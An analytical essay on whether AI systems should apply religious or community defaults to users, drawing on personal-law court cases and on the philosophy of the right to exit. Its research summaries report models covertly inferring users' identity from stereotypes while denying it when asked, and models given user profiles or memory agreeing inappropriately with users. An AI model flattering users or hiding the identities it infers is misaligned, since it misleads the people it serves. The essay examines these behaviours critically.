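Joining a community for strategic reasons is more serious when it harms someone else. Indian law has limited Hindu men to one wife since 1955, while Muslim personal law allowed men up to four. Some married Hindu men therefore converted to Islam and married again without divorcing.

Meena Mathur, one of the women in *Sarla Mudgal v Union of India* (1995), had been married for ten years and had three children when she learned that her husband Jitender had converted and married again. India's Supreme Court held that conversion does not dissolve a Hindu marriage, so the second marriage was void and the husband could be punished for bigamy. The court reaffirmed the ruling five years later in *Lily Thomas v Union of India*. According to a report on the Delhi High Court's website, men had been using conversion in this way "for a long time past", believing that it freed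 them to remarry.

The ruling tied the spouses' obligations to the law under which they had married, and one spouse could not change that law for both by changing religion. This protects the first wife without requiring a court to decide whether her husband sincerely believes in Islam. The judges could have considered sincerity, since official papers still gave one husband's religion as Hindu after his conversion, but their ruling did not depend on it.

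It did less for the second wife, Sunita Narula, who had converted along with Jitender Mathur and had a son with him. She told the court that he had since gone back to Hinduism and was not supporting her, and that neither community's law protected her.

### The same methods in an assistant

Each of the legal methods has a rough equivalent in an AI system.

| Method in law | Equivalent in an assistant | Example | Typical failure |
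|---|---|---|---|
| State registration | The deploying organization sets it | A hospital passes on the religion from a patient's admission form | The entry is old, or a relative filled it in |
| The group's own decision | The community certifies it | A church gives its members an access code | People like M are left out |
| A judge examines descent or practice | The system infers it | The assistant remembers questions about a fast | The guess follows a stereotype, and the user never learns of it |
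| Self-declaration | The user states it | She asks for an answer from within her faith | She doesn't know that she can ask |

Certification has an extra drawback for the 19-year-old woman. If her community issues the code, the community may be able to withdraw it, and perhaps to find out that she uses it. She might reasonably not want any elder to know she has been asking an assistant about marriage.

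Inferring a user's membership is the method least like a judge's. A judge hears the person concerned and gives reasons, and a higher court can overrule the decision. An assistant that infers a user's religion usually does so without asking, and the user can't contest a conclusion she has never seen. European data protection law also gives information about religious belief some of its strictest protection.

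Users' false claims of membership are mostly harmless. If a novelist tells an assistant that she is a nun, she gets an answer meant for a nun, and no one is harmed. *Sarla Mudgal* shows an exception. If a married Hindu man tells an assistant that he has become a Muslim and asks how to take a second wife, the assistant has good reason to explain what Islam teaches about marriage, but his statement does not affect his first wife's rights. The assistant should ask how he married her and tell him that his conversion did not end that marriage. A user's stated membership can safely change the perspective of an answer as long as it never reduces anyone else's protection.

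### What models infer from a conversation

Inference needs the most scrutiny because it can happen without anyone deciding that it should. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran 14,000 simulated conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. In each, the user said hello and then asked for advice six times, about topics such as food, drinks and hobbies. Some conversations mentioned neutral items, such as bread, and others mentioned items that fit a stereotype, such as miso soup for an Asian user. Some users stated their age, gender, race or class at the start, and others did not.

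The researchers checked what a model had inferred about the user with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity. When users had not stated their identity, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8 per cent of Gemma's conversations about stereotypically Asian items and in 7.4 per cent of its neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero.

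Asking the models directly would have revealed almost none of this. When the user asked about race or another trait, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers. But after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, the user asked for a story about themselves at a festival "from my culture", and Llama included Korean street food and K-pop. A company that tested for hidden assignment by having users ask "What religion do you think I am?" could find no sign of it even if the model was still assigning them to groups.

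Even when users stated an identity, the models sometimes inferred a different one. When users stated their gender and then discussed things associated with another, the probe showed that Llama had the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. For users who introduced themselves as white or as non-binary, the probe on Gemma showed the group suggested by stereotypes more often than the stated one.

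Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the group the user had named. When the user had named no group, adjusting it towards "no information" generally failed to remove the stereotype from answers to indirect questions, and the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. If larger models behave the same way, a company will find it easier to make an assistant go by what a user says about herself than to stop it from guessing when she says nothing.

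These models are small and old, and religion was not among the traits tested. Most real conversations also contain fewer than six stereotyped requests in a row. A probe can detect information that has little effect on what a model writes, and the effect on the text was smaller, though not trivial. When the stated gender and the stereotype conflicted, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in 7.8 to 26.3 per cent more of its answers to indirect questions.

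Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, 2025) tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a model that has since been replaced. They gave it four opinions typical of Republican voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, or the four opposite opinions, without naming a party. They entered the opinions either as custom instructions or through conversations that ChatGPT saved to its memory. Then they asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those for a user who had stated no opinions.

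When asked for three things that would improve the world, the version of ChatGPT with Republican opinions in its instructions recommended church programs and secure borders. The Democratic version recommended universal education and action on climate change. None of the four opinions had mentioned churches, borders or the climate. ChatGPT apparently inferred a whole political identity from a few opinions and answered accordingly, as a community default would. But its choice of news stories showed no relation to politics, and its answers on how climate change affects the world were much alike.

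The study's numbers are weaker evidence than its examples. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers as the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The Republican and Democratic versions overlapped by 0.24 on average, whether they used memory or instructions. The two Democratic versions, one using memory and the other using instructions, overlapped by 0.30, but the two Republican versions overlapped by only 0.23. By this measure, two users with the same Republican opinions got answers about as different as users with opposite politics did. Most questions were asked only once per version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

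The user with no stated opinions got answers closest to those of the Democratic version with instructions, at 0.32. If that reflects a real lean, a Republican who tells ChatGPT nothing already gets answers closer to those a Democrat would get. This is the best argument for letting the assistant adapt to the user, though it could do so just as well by asking about the user's views as by guessing them.

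### Age prediction as a precedent

Consumer chatbots already sort their users by age. OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. As the company described it then, a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use over time. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the stricter teenage rules. Adults wrongly placed under these rules can check this in their account settings and appeal through Persona, an outside verification company, for example by taking a selfie.

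Much of this would be good practice for assigning people to any kind of group. The company is open about sorting people, has decided in advance which mistake it would rather make, and offers a quick way to correct that mistake. An adult who wants to write an explicit love scene will also notice when ChatGPT refuses, whereas a community default that only changes the order of points in an answer is much harder to notice.

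The appeal is the hardest part to carry over. Most people can prove their age, sometimes with a selfie, but no such proof could have settled whether M was Jewish, because his synagogue and the Chief Rabbi's office disagreed. In practice the user's own word would have to be final, because a company that demanded proof would be deciding who belongs, as the officials in Moravia did. The European Court of Human Rights leaned the same way in *Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018), when it objected to Greece applying religious law to a Muslim man's estate against his own choice.

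If a user's word is enough to correct a company's guess about which community they belong to, the company could have just asked. Companies predict age because asking doesn't work well, since a boy of 14 has an obvious reason to say he is 20. But few people have any reason to lie about their religion to get advice on a wedding. The main reason for predicting age therefore doesn't apply to value communities, unless membership unlocks something that outsiders want.

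Companies should also handle doubt about a user's religion differently from doubt about age. If a company is unsure of a user's age, it can apply the stricter rules, which at worst will irritate an adult. No religion's rules offer a similarly safe choice, so a company unsure of a user's religion can only fall back on the general default, as New Zealand does with a blank form.

### How often a good classifier would be wrong

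Suppose a community makes up 2 per cent of an assistant's million users, and a classifier that predicts membership is right 95 per cent of the time for members and non-members alike. It correctly flags 19,000 of the 20,000 members, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980,000 non-members, or 49,000 people. As a result, 72 per cent of the 68,000 people it flags do not belong to the community.

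In general, if *p* is the community's share of users and *a* is the classifier's accuracy, the share of flagged people who don't belong is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

The smaller the community, the worse the result, even though the classifier is equally accurate throughout.

| Community's share of a million users | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged people who don't belong |
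|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285,000 | 35,000 | 11% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 32% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 49,000 | 72% |
| 0.2% | 1,900 | 49,900 | 96% |

Inferring membership works worst for small communities, which have the strongest case for a community default because a general default is most likely to neglect them.

A company could do better than this. With 98 per cent accuracy, half the people flagged in the 2 per cent community would be members. For 95 per cent of those flagged to be members, a classifier that still found 19,000 members could wrongly flag only about one non-member in a thousand. That may be possible for somebody who has talked to an assistant every day for a year, but there is much less evidence about a new user. The company could also flag only the clearest cases. It would then miss many members, but they would get the general default like everybody else, which seems tolerable.

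The same arithmetic applies to asking people whether they are members. If one non-member in 200 taps the wrong box or answers as a joke, 4,900 people join a community of 20,000 by mistake. But they can see what they have chosen, and most would presumably correct it.

The people most likely to be wrongly flagged are those close to the community: spouses, neighbors of a similar faith, students writing essays about it, and above all people who have left. A woman who left two years ago may have the same surname, vocabulary and worries about her parents as her sister who stayed. Suppose there are 4,000 such people among the million users and the classifier flags half of them. These 2,000 would be only about 4 per cent of the 49,000 mistakes, but the assistant would be applying the norms they had left. The 19-year-old would be flagged correctly, probably with high confidence, while she was deciding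 whether to leave.

### Several communities, or none

The arithmetic also assumes that every user either is or is not a member, which the judges in *JFS* could not assume. Lord Phillips described two overlapping groups of Jews. One consists of people descended from a Jewish woman through the female line, some of whom may not know of that descent. The other is an ethnic group as defined in *Mandla v Dowell Lee* (1983), a case about a Sikh boy's turban. Under that definition, an ethnic group must have a long shared history and a cultural tradition, and someone who joins it counts as a member if he feels he is one and the other members accept him.

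M failed the first test and would probably pass the second. If a classifier labeled him "Jewish", his own synagogue would agree but the Chief Rabbi's office would not. Somebody has to decide whose answer counts as correct before anyone can measure a classifier's accuracy, and for people at the edge of a community, that decision is most of the dispute.

Many people belong to several communities at once. A Catholic nurse who is active in her union and whose grandparents were Hindu might want Catholic advice about Lent, the union's view of a strike, and her grandmother's customs for a funeral. An assistant that recorded only one community for her would have to discard two of these, and one that recorded all three would have to guess which applies when she asks whether to work on Christmas Day during a strike. Personal law partly avoids this problem because it covers only a few subjects, mostly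 family matters, and gives each person one law for them. People ask assistants about many other subjects too. It seems better to attach the norms to each question, and let the nurse say which tradition she wants the answer to draw on.

Other people have no value community, or none that they would name. Nearly three in ten American adults have no religious affiliation, according to the Pew Research Center. An assistant should not give them a secular community default, because it can infer little about a person's values from their lack of religion, as the case of the non-religious Chinese woman in Zhu and colleagues' data shows. People with no community should get the general default, and it should be as good as anyone else's, unlike in Lebanon, where couples without a sect have often had to fly to Cyprus to marry.

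### One assistant, two faiths

Plural legal systems need a rule for couples who bring two laws to one marriage, and they have tried several.

- The husband's law governs. The Dutch East Indies adopted this rule in 1898, and a woman who married into another population group took on her husband's legal status.
- The law of the ceremony governs. In Lebanon, the religious authority that married a couple generally keeps jurisdiction over the marriage. Christians from different churches normally marry in the husband's, but they can agree in writing on the wife's.
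- One community's law governs all mixed cases. Egypt long applied Islamic law to Christian couples from different denominations. Since this made divorce easier, some spouses changed church in order to get one.
- A separate law governs. Mixed couples in India can use the civil Special Marriage Act, and the Burgundian king's laws covered disputes between Burgundians and Romans.

Suppose a Catholic woman and her Muslim husband share one account with an assistant. He pays for the account and has written most of the messages. She types, "Should we have our daughter baptized?"

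An assistant that relied on the account's history would apply something like the husband's rule to her, though nobody intended it, because it would have more messages from him than from her. It might therefore treat the baptism as a problem to be managed. A better option, equivalent to the law of the ceremony, is a setting that both spouses choose when they open the account. But the setting they chose as newlyweds may not suit them once they are parents, and their daughter had no say in it.

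The separate law seems the best model for questions that concern both parents. The assistant would answer from the general default, explain what each tradition teaches about the child, and perhaps mention how other mixed couples have handled the same question. Either parent could still ask for advice from within one faith. The drawback is that a couple who had already decided to raise the child as a Catholic would have to say so, but they could do that in one sentence.

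Shared accounts also create a risk that family courts don't face. Suppose the wife has been asking the assistant whether she still believes in God. If it silently adjusts to what it has inferred, its next answer about the baptism may mention parents who are losing their faith, and her husband may read it.

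## The right to leave

An assistant's guess about a user's community does less harm if the user can easily undo it, whether the guess is wrong or the user no longer wants to belong. Many political philosophers make a similar argument about communities themselves, that a group may ask a great deal of its members as long as they can leave. How reassuring this is depends on whether "can leave" means that members are permitted to go (formal exit) or that they are able to bear the consequences of going (effective exit). Unlike permission, this ability comes in degrees, and it may differ greatly even between two sisters in the same house.

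### Kukathas: leave people free to go

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives exit more weight than almost anyone else. In *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and later writings, he starts from the fact that people disagree deeply about how to live. Some don't greatly value choosing for themselves, so a state that makes every group teach its members to be independent is imposing one idea of a good life on people who reject it. Kukathas would have the state protect freedom of association instead, which includes the freedom to leave.

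Kukathas calls exit the individual's "only fundamental right", in a passage quoted in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006). He holds that all other rights either derive from it or are for the community to grant. He pictures a free society as an archipelago whose islands are associations that the state does not reform. Members who will not follow an association's rules must leave or face exclusion, as *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains.

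Kukathas adds two conditions. A wider society must be willing to take in those who leave, since a right to leave is worth little to someone with nowhere to go. Communities must also refrain from "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", although the legal philosopher Leslie Green doubts that this limit follows from the rest of Kukathas's argument.

Freedom of association supports an assistant run by a seminary much better than it supports a community default, even one that users can switch off. The seminary's students joined it, but a user whom a company has classed as a Muslim without telling her has not joined anything by opening an account. The company therefore can't claim the authority of an association over her.

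### Okin and Green: who can afford to go

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers and marry earlier, sometimes against their will. Their upbringing also teaches them to put other people's wishes first, so leaving may hardly occur to them. Okin therefore asked for "realistic rights of exit". Cannold, in *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, takes this to mean that a liberal state should tolerate a group's discrimination against women only if those women are truly free to leave and build a life elsewhere. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar similarly objects that relying on exit leaves the injured person to solve the problem alone.

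Fagan separates three obstacles that a woman might face. Her community may forbid what she wants to do. It may allow it but punish her, for example by banishing her. Or leaving may mean losing her sense of who she is. He illustrates the third with Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. These women had the same right to divorce as any Dutch woman, but they had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband and that marriage made her a mature woman. Their parents often would not take them back because of the shame.

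This is good evidence that people with equal rights can have very unequal chances of leaving. It is weaker evidence for Fagan's claim that some women cannot conceive of leaving, since the woman he quotes at length describes her situation very clearly. For her, the obstacles may have been mostly slander, poverty and loneliness. The distinction matters because money and a safe place to live would help with those obstacles, but would not give a new sense of self to a woman who cannot conceive of leaving.

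Green argues in *Rights of Exit* (1998) that the right to leave a group is not enough to protect its members. If a government censored its citizens, nobody would accept the reply that they could emigrate. Yet churches, families and ethnic groups restrict their members in ways that would be unjust in a state, and people tell those who complain to "love it or leave it". That answer would be good enough only if leaving a group were so much less risky than leaving a country that members needed no other rights, and often it isn't. An emigrant can keep her religion and telephone her mother, but a woman who leaves a strict community may lose both, and with them much of what makes her life worth living.

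Kukathas replied that a choice can be free even when a person stands to lose a great deal by it, because people can freely take large risks. A surgeon who would lose a large salary by resigning is still free to resign. He also thinks it doesn't matter how people came to want what they want: "A person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free." He worries about giving the state the power to reform communities, since states have often used such power badly. A daughter might agree with him if the alternative to leaving were a prosecution that imprisoned her father and left her mother without an income.

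Green accepts that people can freely take risks, but thinks this doesn't settle whether the freedom to leave makes other protections unnecessary. He seems right that a person can be free to leave and still need them. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience, so he should find their argument harder to reject. They argue that protecting conscience requires the capability to leave as well as permission. If a woman no longer holds her community's faith but stays because she has no money for rent, permission to leave does very little to protect her conscience.

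### Leaving with nothing

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada considered how much members may lose when they leave a religious community. Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and hold all property in common. Colonies support their members but pay them no wages or share of the profits. A Manitoba colony expelled two men after they turned to another church, and they sued for a share of the assets they had spent years helping to build. The court rejected their claim and, as Green summarizes it, upheld the group's religious autonomy.

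Justice Pigeon dissented. He thought that freedom of religion had to include the freedom to abandon a religion, and that the colony's rule made this "as nearly impossible as can be". A man of 50 with no savings, house or bank account has the formal right to leave but little means of starting again. The colony had a case too, because its members had accepted common ownership as part of their faith, and a few departing members could have ruined it by each taking a full share of the farm. A payment large enough to start again, but smaller than a full share, would have largely met both concerns, but neither side had asked for one.

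The court was stricter about procedure in a later case, *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992). The colony had expelled several members without telling them that a meeting would consider their expulsion. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment, three young people who were not yet members had to leave without any warning that they could lose their home for supporting the wrong side. The court held that the colony owed its members notice and a chance to respond. These protections help people who want to stay, but not those who want to leave and can't afford to.

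Users of an assistant also build up saved conversations, plans and half-written letters over the years. A company should not make them give these up to get rid of a default.

### Schooling and later choices

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) was about what children would need to know if they later left their community. Wisconsin required school attendance until 16. Three Amish fathers took their children out after eighth grade, at 14 or 15, because they believed high school would draw the children away from their faith and salvation. The state fined each father five dollars, but the US Supreme Court ruled for the parents. It found that the Amish gave teenagers their own practical training, and that one or two more years of school would add little to it. The court also saw no evidence that people who left the Amish became a burden on society.

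Justice Douglas dissented in part because the court had weighed the parents' freedom against the state's interest and left out the children. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school on religious grounds. Douglas wanted the lower courts to ask the other two, since a child might wish to become a pianist or an astronaut. Justice White, who agreed with the result, wrote that some Amish children might later want other work and that the state could try to prepare them for it.

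The court found that people who left did not become a burden on the public, but Okin's question is about the people themselves. Someone who leaves can support himself as a carpenter and still have lost the chance to enter any occupation that requires a diploma. But one or two years is a small part of an education, and the Amish children would have learned most of what they knew about the outside world somewhere other than ninth grade.

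Suppose a religious school gives every pupil an account with an AI assistant, set to a community default that the school has chosen. Pupils may change the default when they turn 18. By then, a girl who has asked the assistant questions since she was 11 may never have read how people pay for college without their parents' help, or that women from families like hers have done it. She can change the setting, but she has little idea why she would want to. Parents and schools have real authority over children, and a default for a child of 11 can reasonably differ from one for an adult. But if the school justifies its default by the children's later freedom to leave, it has to let them learn enough to use that freedom.

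### A certificate to leave

Members in the Canadian and American cases stood to lose a lot by leaving, but they did not need anyone's approval. Lina Joy, a Malaysian born in 1964, needed approval to leave Islam. Her parents were Malay Muslims and named her Azlina binti Jailani. According to the Malaysian Court of Appeal's judgment in *Lina Joy v Majlis Agama Islam Wilayah Persekutuan* (2005), she said that she had never believed in Islam, and that she had believed in Christianity since 1990 and attended Mass every Sunday. She produced a certificate of her 1998 baptism.

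Lina Joy wanted the word "Islam" removed from her identity card. Her practical reason, according to Becket's *Lina Joy v. Majlis Agama Islam Wilayah Persekutuan*, was that she wanted to marry a Catholic and Muslims cannot marry under Malaysia's civil marriage law. Becket is a religious-liberty group that filed a brief in the case. Malaysiakini's *No joy for Lina* reports that the registration department refused to change the card without a syariah (Islamic law) court order certifying that she had renounced Islam. In May 2007 a majority of the Federal Court agreed that only a syariah court could certify her conversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Lina Joy judgment* (2007).

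*Malaysian court tells convert she must stay Muslim* (The Christian Century, 2007) quotes the Chief Justice as saying of a woman who said she had left Islam, "She cannot simply at her own whims enter or leave her religion." She had held her new faith for seventeen years, which is hard to call a whim. A state with personal law has a reason to want some formality, because a change of religion can alter the rights of a spouse or an heir. But the court left the decision to an authority of the religion she said she had left, when a signed declaration to a civil registrar would have given other people the same certainty. Applying to that authority was also dangerous. The article reported that she risked jail for apostasy and was believed to be in hiding.

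A company could reproduce part of this by accident. If a congregation issues the codes that turn on a community default, and only the congregation can cancel them, a member who wants to leave has to tell the congregation. Unlike in a family court, no third party's rights depend on the change, so the company has no reason to ask for a certificate, an explanation or even confirmation.

### A widow who lost three-quarters of her inheritance

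Greece had long applied Islamic law to family matters among the Muslims of Thrace, in the northeast of the country. In 2003 Moustafa Molla Sali, a member of that community, made an ordinary Greek will before a notary, leaving everything to his wife, Chatitze. After he died in 2008, his two sisters claimed three-quarters of the property. They argued that Islamic law governed a Muslim's estate and did not recognize such a will.

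Two Greek courts upheld the will because he had been as free as any other Greek to make one. In 2013 the Court of Cassation, the country's highest civil court, disagreed, and his widow lost three-quarters of what he had left her. She later argued that the courts should have asked whether he was a practicing Muslim. The Court of Cassation answered that the strength of his religious feeling had no legal effect. He was subject to the law because he belonged to the Muslim community, and his notarized will did not exempt him.

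The government, by contrast, said that Thrace's Muslims were "absolutely free" to choose between the civil courts and the muftis, the religious officials who decided such cases, according to a United Nations document of January 2014, three months after the 2013 ruling. The government added that Greek courts would not enforce a mufti's decision that violated the constitution. Between 2007 and 2014, the courts in two Thracian towns refused 51 of the 917 decisions they ruled on. Legal commentators thought that in most cases the judges were merely ratifying the mufti's decision.

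The case then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where 17 judges ruled unanimously for the widow in *Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018). Their main ground was discrimination, since a non-Muslim's widow would have kept everything. But they also described a right that bears directly on community defaults, the right to choose not to be treated as a member of a minority. The court said that a state may look for some objective connection to the group when someone wants to be treated as a member, but not when someone wants out: "The choice in question is completely free, provided it is informed." The state and the other members must both respect that choice, and the state may not protect a minority's identity at the expense of members who don't want to follow its practices.

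Greece had changed its law in January 2018, while the case was pending. Civil law now governs these family disputes unless both parties ask the mufti to decide. It also governs a Muslim's estate unless the person declares before a notary that Islamic law should apply. The reform stopped assigning people to religious law instead of only letting them leave it, so a Thracian Muslim who does nothing gets the same law as other Greeks. The equivalent for an assistant would be to replace the community default with a setting that each user chooses.

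The change came too late for the widow. A further judgment in June 2020 gave Greece a year to restore her ownership, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *Sharia and its application*. The change also cannot guarantee that later choices are free. *On aims, means, and unintended consequences*, an article about the case, questions how voluntary it is to opt into a minority's law when family and peers pressure women to do so. A bride's relatives may make clear that a decent woman would sign the joint request. A notary at least sees the person who signs and might notice if she is frightened. An assistant can't tell whether the woman chose the religious setting herself or her brother chose it on her phone.

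### What leaving a default would take

Together, the cases suggest five requirements for exit from a community default.

| Requirement | What the company would do | The case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The user can see that the default applies | Name it in her settings and say what it changes | *Molla Sali*: the choice must be informed |
| She can switch it off in one step | Ask for no reason or proof, and leave her saved work alone | *Lina Joy* and *Hofer* |
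| Her family and community don't find out | Send no notice to whoever manages or pays for the account | *Lina Joy*: applying to leave exposed her |
| The company deletes the identity it inferred | Erase the label and avoid rebuilding it | *Molla Sali*: the right not to be treated as a member |
| She can learn about life outside | Include this information in every community default | *Yoder*: the children's later choices |

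The first requirement conflicts with OpenAI's current guidance, under which a model should use what it knows about a person "silently or naturally" where possible. It can also conflict with the need for secrecy. Printing "answering from within your tradition" above each reply would keep the 19-year-old informed, but if she switched the default off, her father could pick up her phone and see that the line had gone. It would be safer to show the default on a settings page and let her set it aside for a single conversation that the app does not save.

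No design can hide everything. If her college or her father's business manages the account, the administrator may be able to read the conversations themselves. The company should tell her this before she writes anything she wouldn't want the administrator to see. It should not offer her a "private" setting if the administrator can still read what she writes there.

The company can erase the label "observant", but if it keeps her old questions about the fast, the model may infer the same thing again. Erasing the questions too would delete conversations she may want to keep. A note telling the model not to treat her as observant would preserve the fact she wanted gone. The best solution is probably a general instruction not to infer anyone's religion, which reveals nothing about the people who use it, especially if it is on by default. It may not work completely, because Neplenbroek and colleagues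 found it hard to stop small models from guessing.

The woman of 19 needs practical information about life outside as well as a sentence about her right to refuse. A useful answer would cover which documents to keep with her, how to open a bank account in her own name, and where she could sleep that week. It might also describe how people who left got back in touch with their families, because a break that looks permanent to her may not be. Giving her this information is not telling her to go, and if she stays after reading it, her staying is better evidence of what she wants.

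### When the assistant remembers who she was

A default can also persist after the user has switched it off, if the assistant still remembers the identity it was based on. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how such memories affect whether a model disagrees with the user. They counted cases of "inappropriate agreement", in which a model endorses a claim or a self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They did not treat claims based on faith or values as factual errors.

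They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user. They gave the messages to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, first with no information about the user and then with various kinds of context placed before the message. Another model graded the replies. On a sample of 299, its verdicts matched those of the majority of three human graders 92 per cent of the time.

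| Context placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| A long conversation that reveals a user's character, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics, with no profile | −1.45 |
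| A profile of somebody else | Little change |

The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost the same whether the user's stakes were medium or high. Even without a profile, models gave in 34 per cent of the time to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14 per cent for the most open users.

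Bhattacharjee and colleagues present this as a stress test. The users were invented and the messages were designed to elicit flattery, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary conversation. They reported no separate result for religious identity. Newer models may also do better, and the tiny effect on Claude 4.6 Opus shows that a model can have information about who a user is without flattering her.

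The effect would matter most for someone who is undecided. Suppose the assistant remembers the 19-year-old as a devout daughter who wants to please her parents, and she writes, "I suppose a good daughter doesn't get a say." That deserves a gentle challenge, since many people even within her tradition would say that she does get a say. A model that leans towards agreeing with the person in the profile is less likely to offer one, and she would then hear her resignation repeated by something that seems to know her well. The bias could also work the other way. If she wrote in anger that her parents had never loved her, the same model might agree too readily. The study therefore shows that memory can make an assistant less likely to challenge people when they may need it, but not that memory keeps them in their communities.

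It does support deleting more than the label. Conversations that revealed a user's character had an effect even without a profile, and even when they came from a different user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems might withhold profiles when a task calls for correction or disagreement. Questions about whether to marry or leave home seem obvious candidates.

### Does an easy switch answer Okin?

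A well-designed assistant would largely meet Green's objection as it applies to the default itself, because the user could switch the default off in a few seconds without losing any friends. Measured by how hard it is to leave, a community default is far less oppressive than anything the judges in these cases had to consider.

Okin's objection holds up better because it also concerned who is able to use an exit. In the earlier example, a classifier wrongly flagged 2,000 former members. If one in 20 finds and uses the switch, 100 people will escape the default and 1,900 will still receive the norms they left. The 100 will probably be better educated, more confident with software and more likely to have a phone that nobody else checks than the other 1,900.

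Defenders of community defaults argue that the company must choose well on users' behalf because people rarely change their settings. But if that is true, few people will use their right to leave. If people do change settings readily, the default is unnecessary, because believers can turn on religious advice themselves. A prominent yearly reminder would make the right to leave effective, but a similar reminder would work just as well for people who want to opt in.

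Software may do more for Okin's concern by helping women leave actual communities. A general assistant can tell a woman at any hour, without telling anyone else, how a tenancy works or what a shelter will ask her. That makes leaving easier, though it won't pay her rent or replace her family. Fagan asks of the right of exit, "exit into what?", and an assistant can help her answer that. A community default that left out such information until a woman turned the default off would withhold it from the women Okin had in mind, so the information has to be available before anyone opts out.

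Okin also thought it unfair to make a woman choose between accepting all of her community's norms and losing the community. The 19-year-old may want to keep her faith and her family but refuse this one man. The switch doesn't give her that option. She needs advice from within her tradition that includes the views of people in it who would take her side.

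## Minorities within minorities

An internal minority consists of the people within a community whom its norms disadvantage. It need not be small, since women can be an internal minority and make up about half of most communities. The same person can also gain from one norm and lose from another. A norm that lets parents choose a daughter's husband gives her mother a say, but the mother may lose under a norm that leaves the family house to the sons. A community therefore has no fixed list of internal minorities, and one has to ask whom each norm disadvantages.

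The 19-year-old who wants to keep her faith but refuse to marry one man is probably in a minority within her community on marriage. An assistant that starts from her community's norms gives a little outside support to whichever side of the family those norms favor. States that recognize group law have long given much stronger support of this kind.

### Shielding a group, or restraining its members

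In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka distinguishes two things a minority might ask for. External protections, such as guaranteed seats in a parliament or a ban on outsiders buying the group's land, shield the group from decisions of the larger society. Internal restrictions limit what the group's own members may do, usually to keep dissent from weakening it. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal and reject internal restrictions that take away members' basic liberties.

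Some rules both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members. Kymlicka's example is land that an indigenous people holds in common. Common ownership stops outsiders from buying the land piece by piece, but it also stops a member from mortgaging her plot to start a business. Kymlicka treats this restriction as a by-product of the protection, which seems right, because it applies to every member and the protection would fail without it. For any rule of this kind, it is useful to ask whether the group could get the same protection without restricting its members, and whether the restriction falls on all of them or only on some.

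A community might also ask an AI company for mixed rules. A rule against mocking its rites would be an external protection, and a rule against telling its members about dissenting clergy would be an internal restriction. A rule that assistants send questions about marriage to the community's own advisers is harder to classify. Its leaders could sincerely describe the rule as protection from a Californian company's ideas about families, but the 19-year-old would still not get an answer from the assistant.

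### Two women who married out

Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico with about 1,350 members. In 1941 she married a Navajo man. Two years earlier, the Pueblo's council had passed an ordinance that gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation and spoke Tewa, its language, but they could not vote in tribal elections and would have no right to inherit her home or stay on the reservation after she died.

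Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under a 1968 act of Congress that forbids tribes to deny anyone the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge ruled for the Pueblo, reasoning that overturning a tribe's membership rules for good motives would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The appeals court ruled for Martinez. It pointed out that the ordinance was fairly recent and poorly identified who was culturally Santa Claran.

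In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without saying whether the ordinance was fair. It held that the tribe was immune from suit and that Congress had deliberately let federal courts enforce the act only by reviewing the detention of people held by a tribe. Other complaints belonged in tribal forums. According to a footnote in the judgment, judicial authority at Santa Clara lay with the tribal council, so Martinez's remaining remedy was to appeal to the body that had made the rule, though she had tried to persuade the tribe before she sued.

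The court had serious reasons for restraint. Lawsuits in distant federal courts could ruin a poor tribe, and outside judges have difficulty with questions of tribal custom. The federal government had also conquered these tribes, so it was badly placed to lecture them. But the ruling left Audrey Martinez with a right to equal protection that no federal court would enforce for her.

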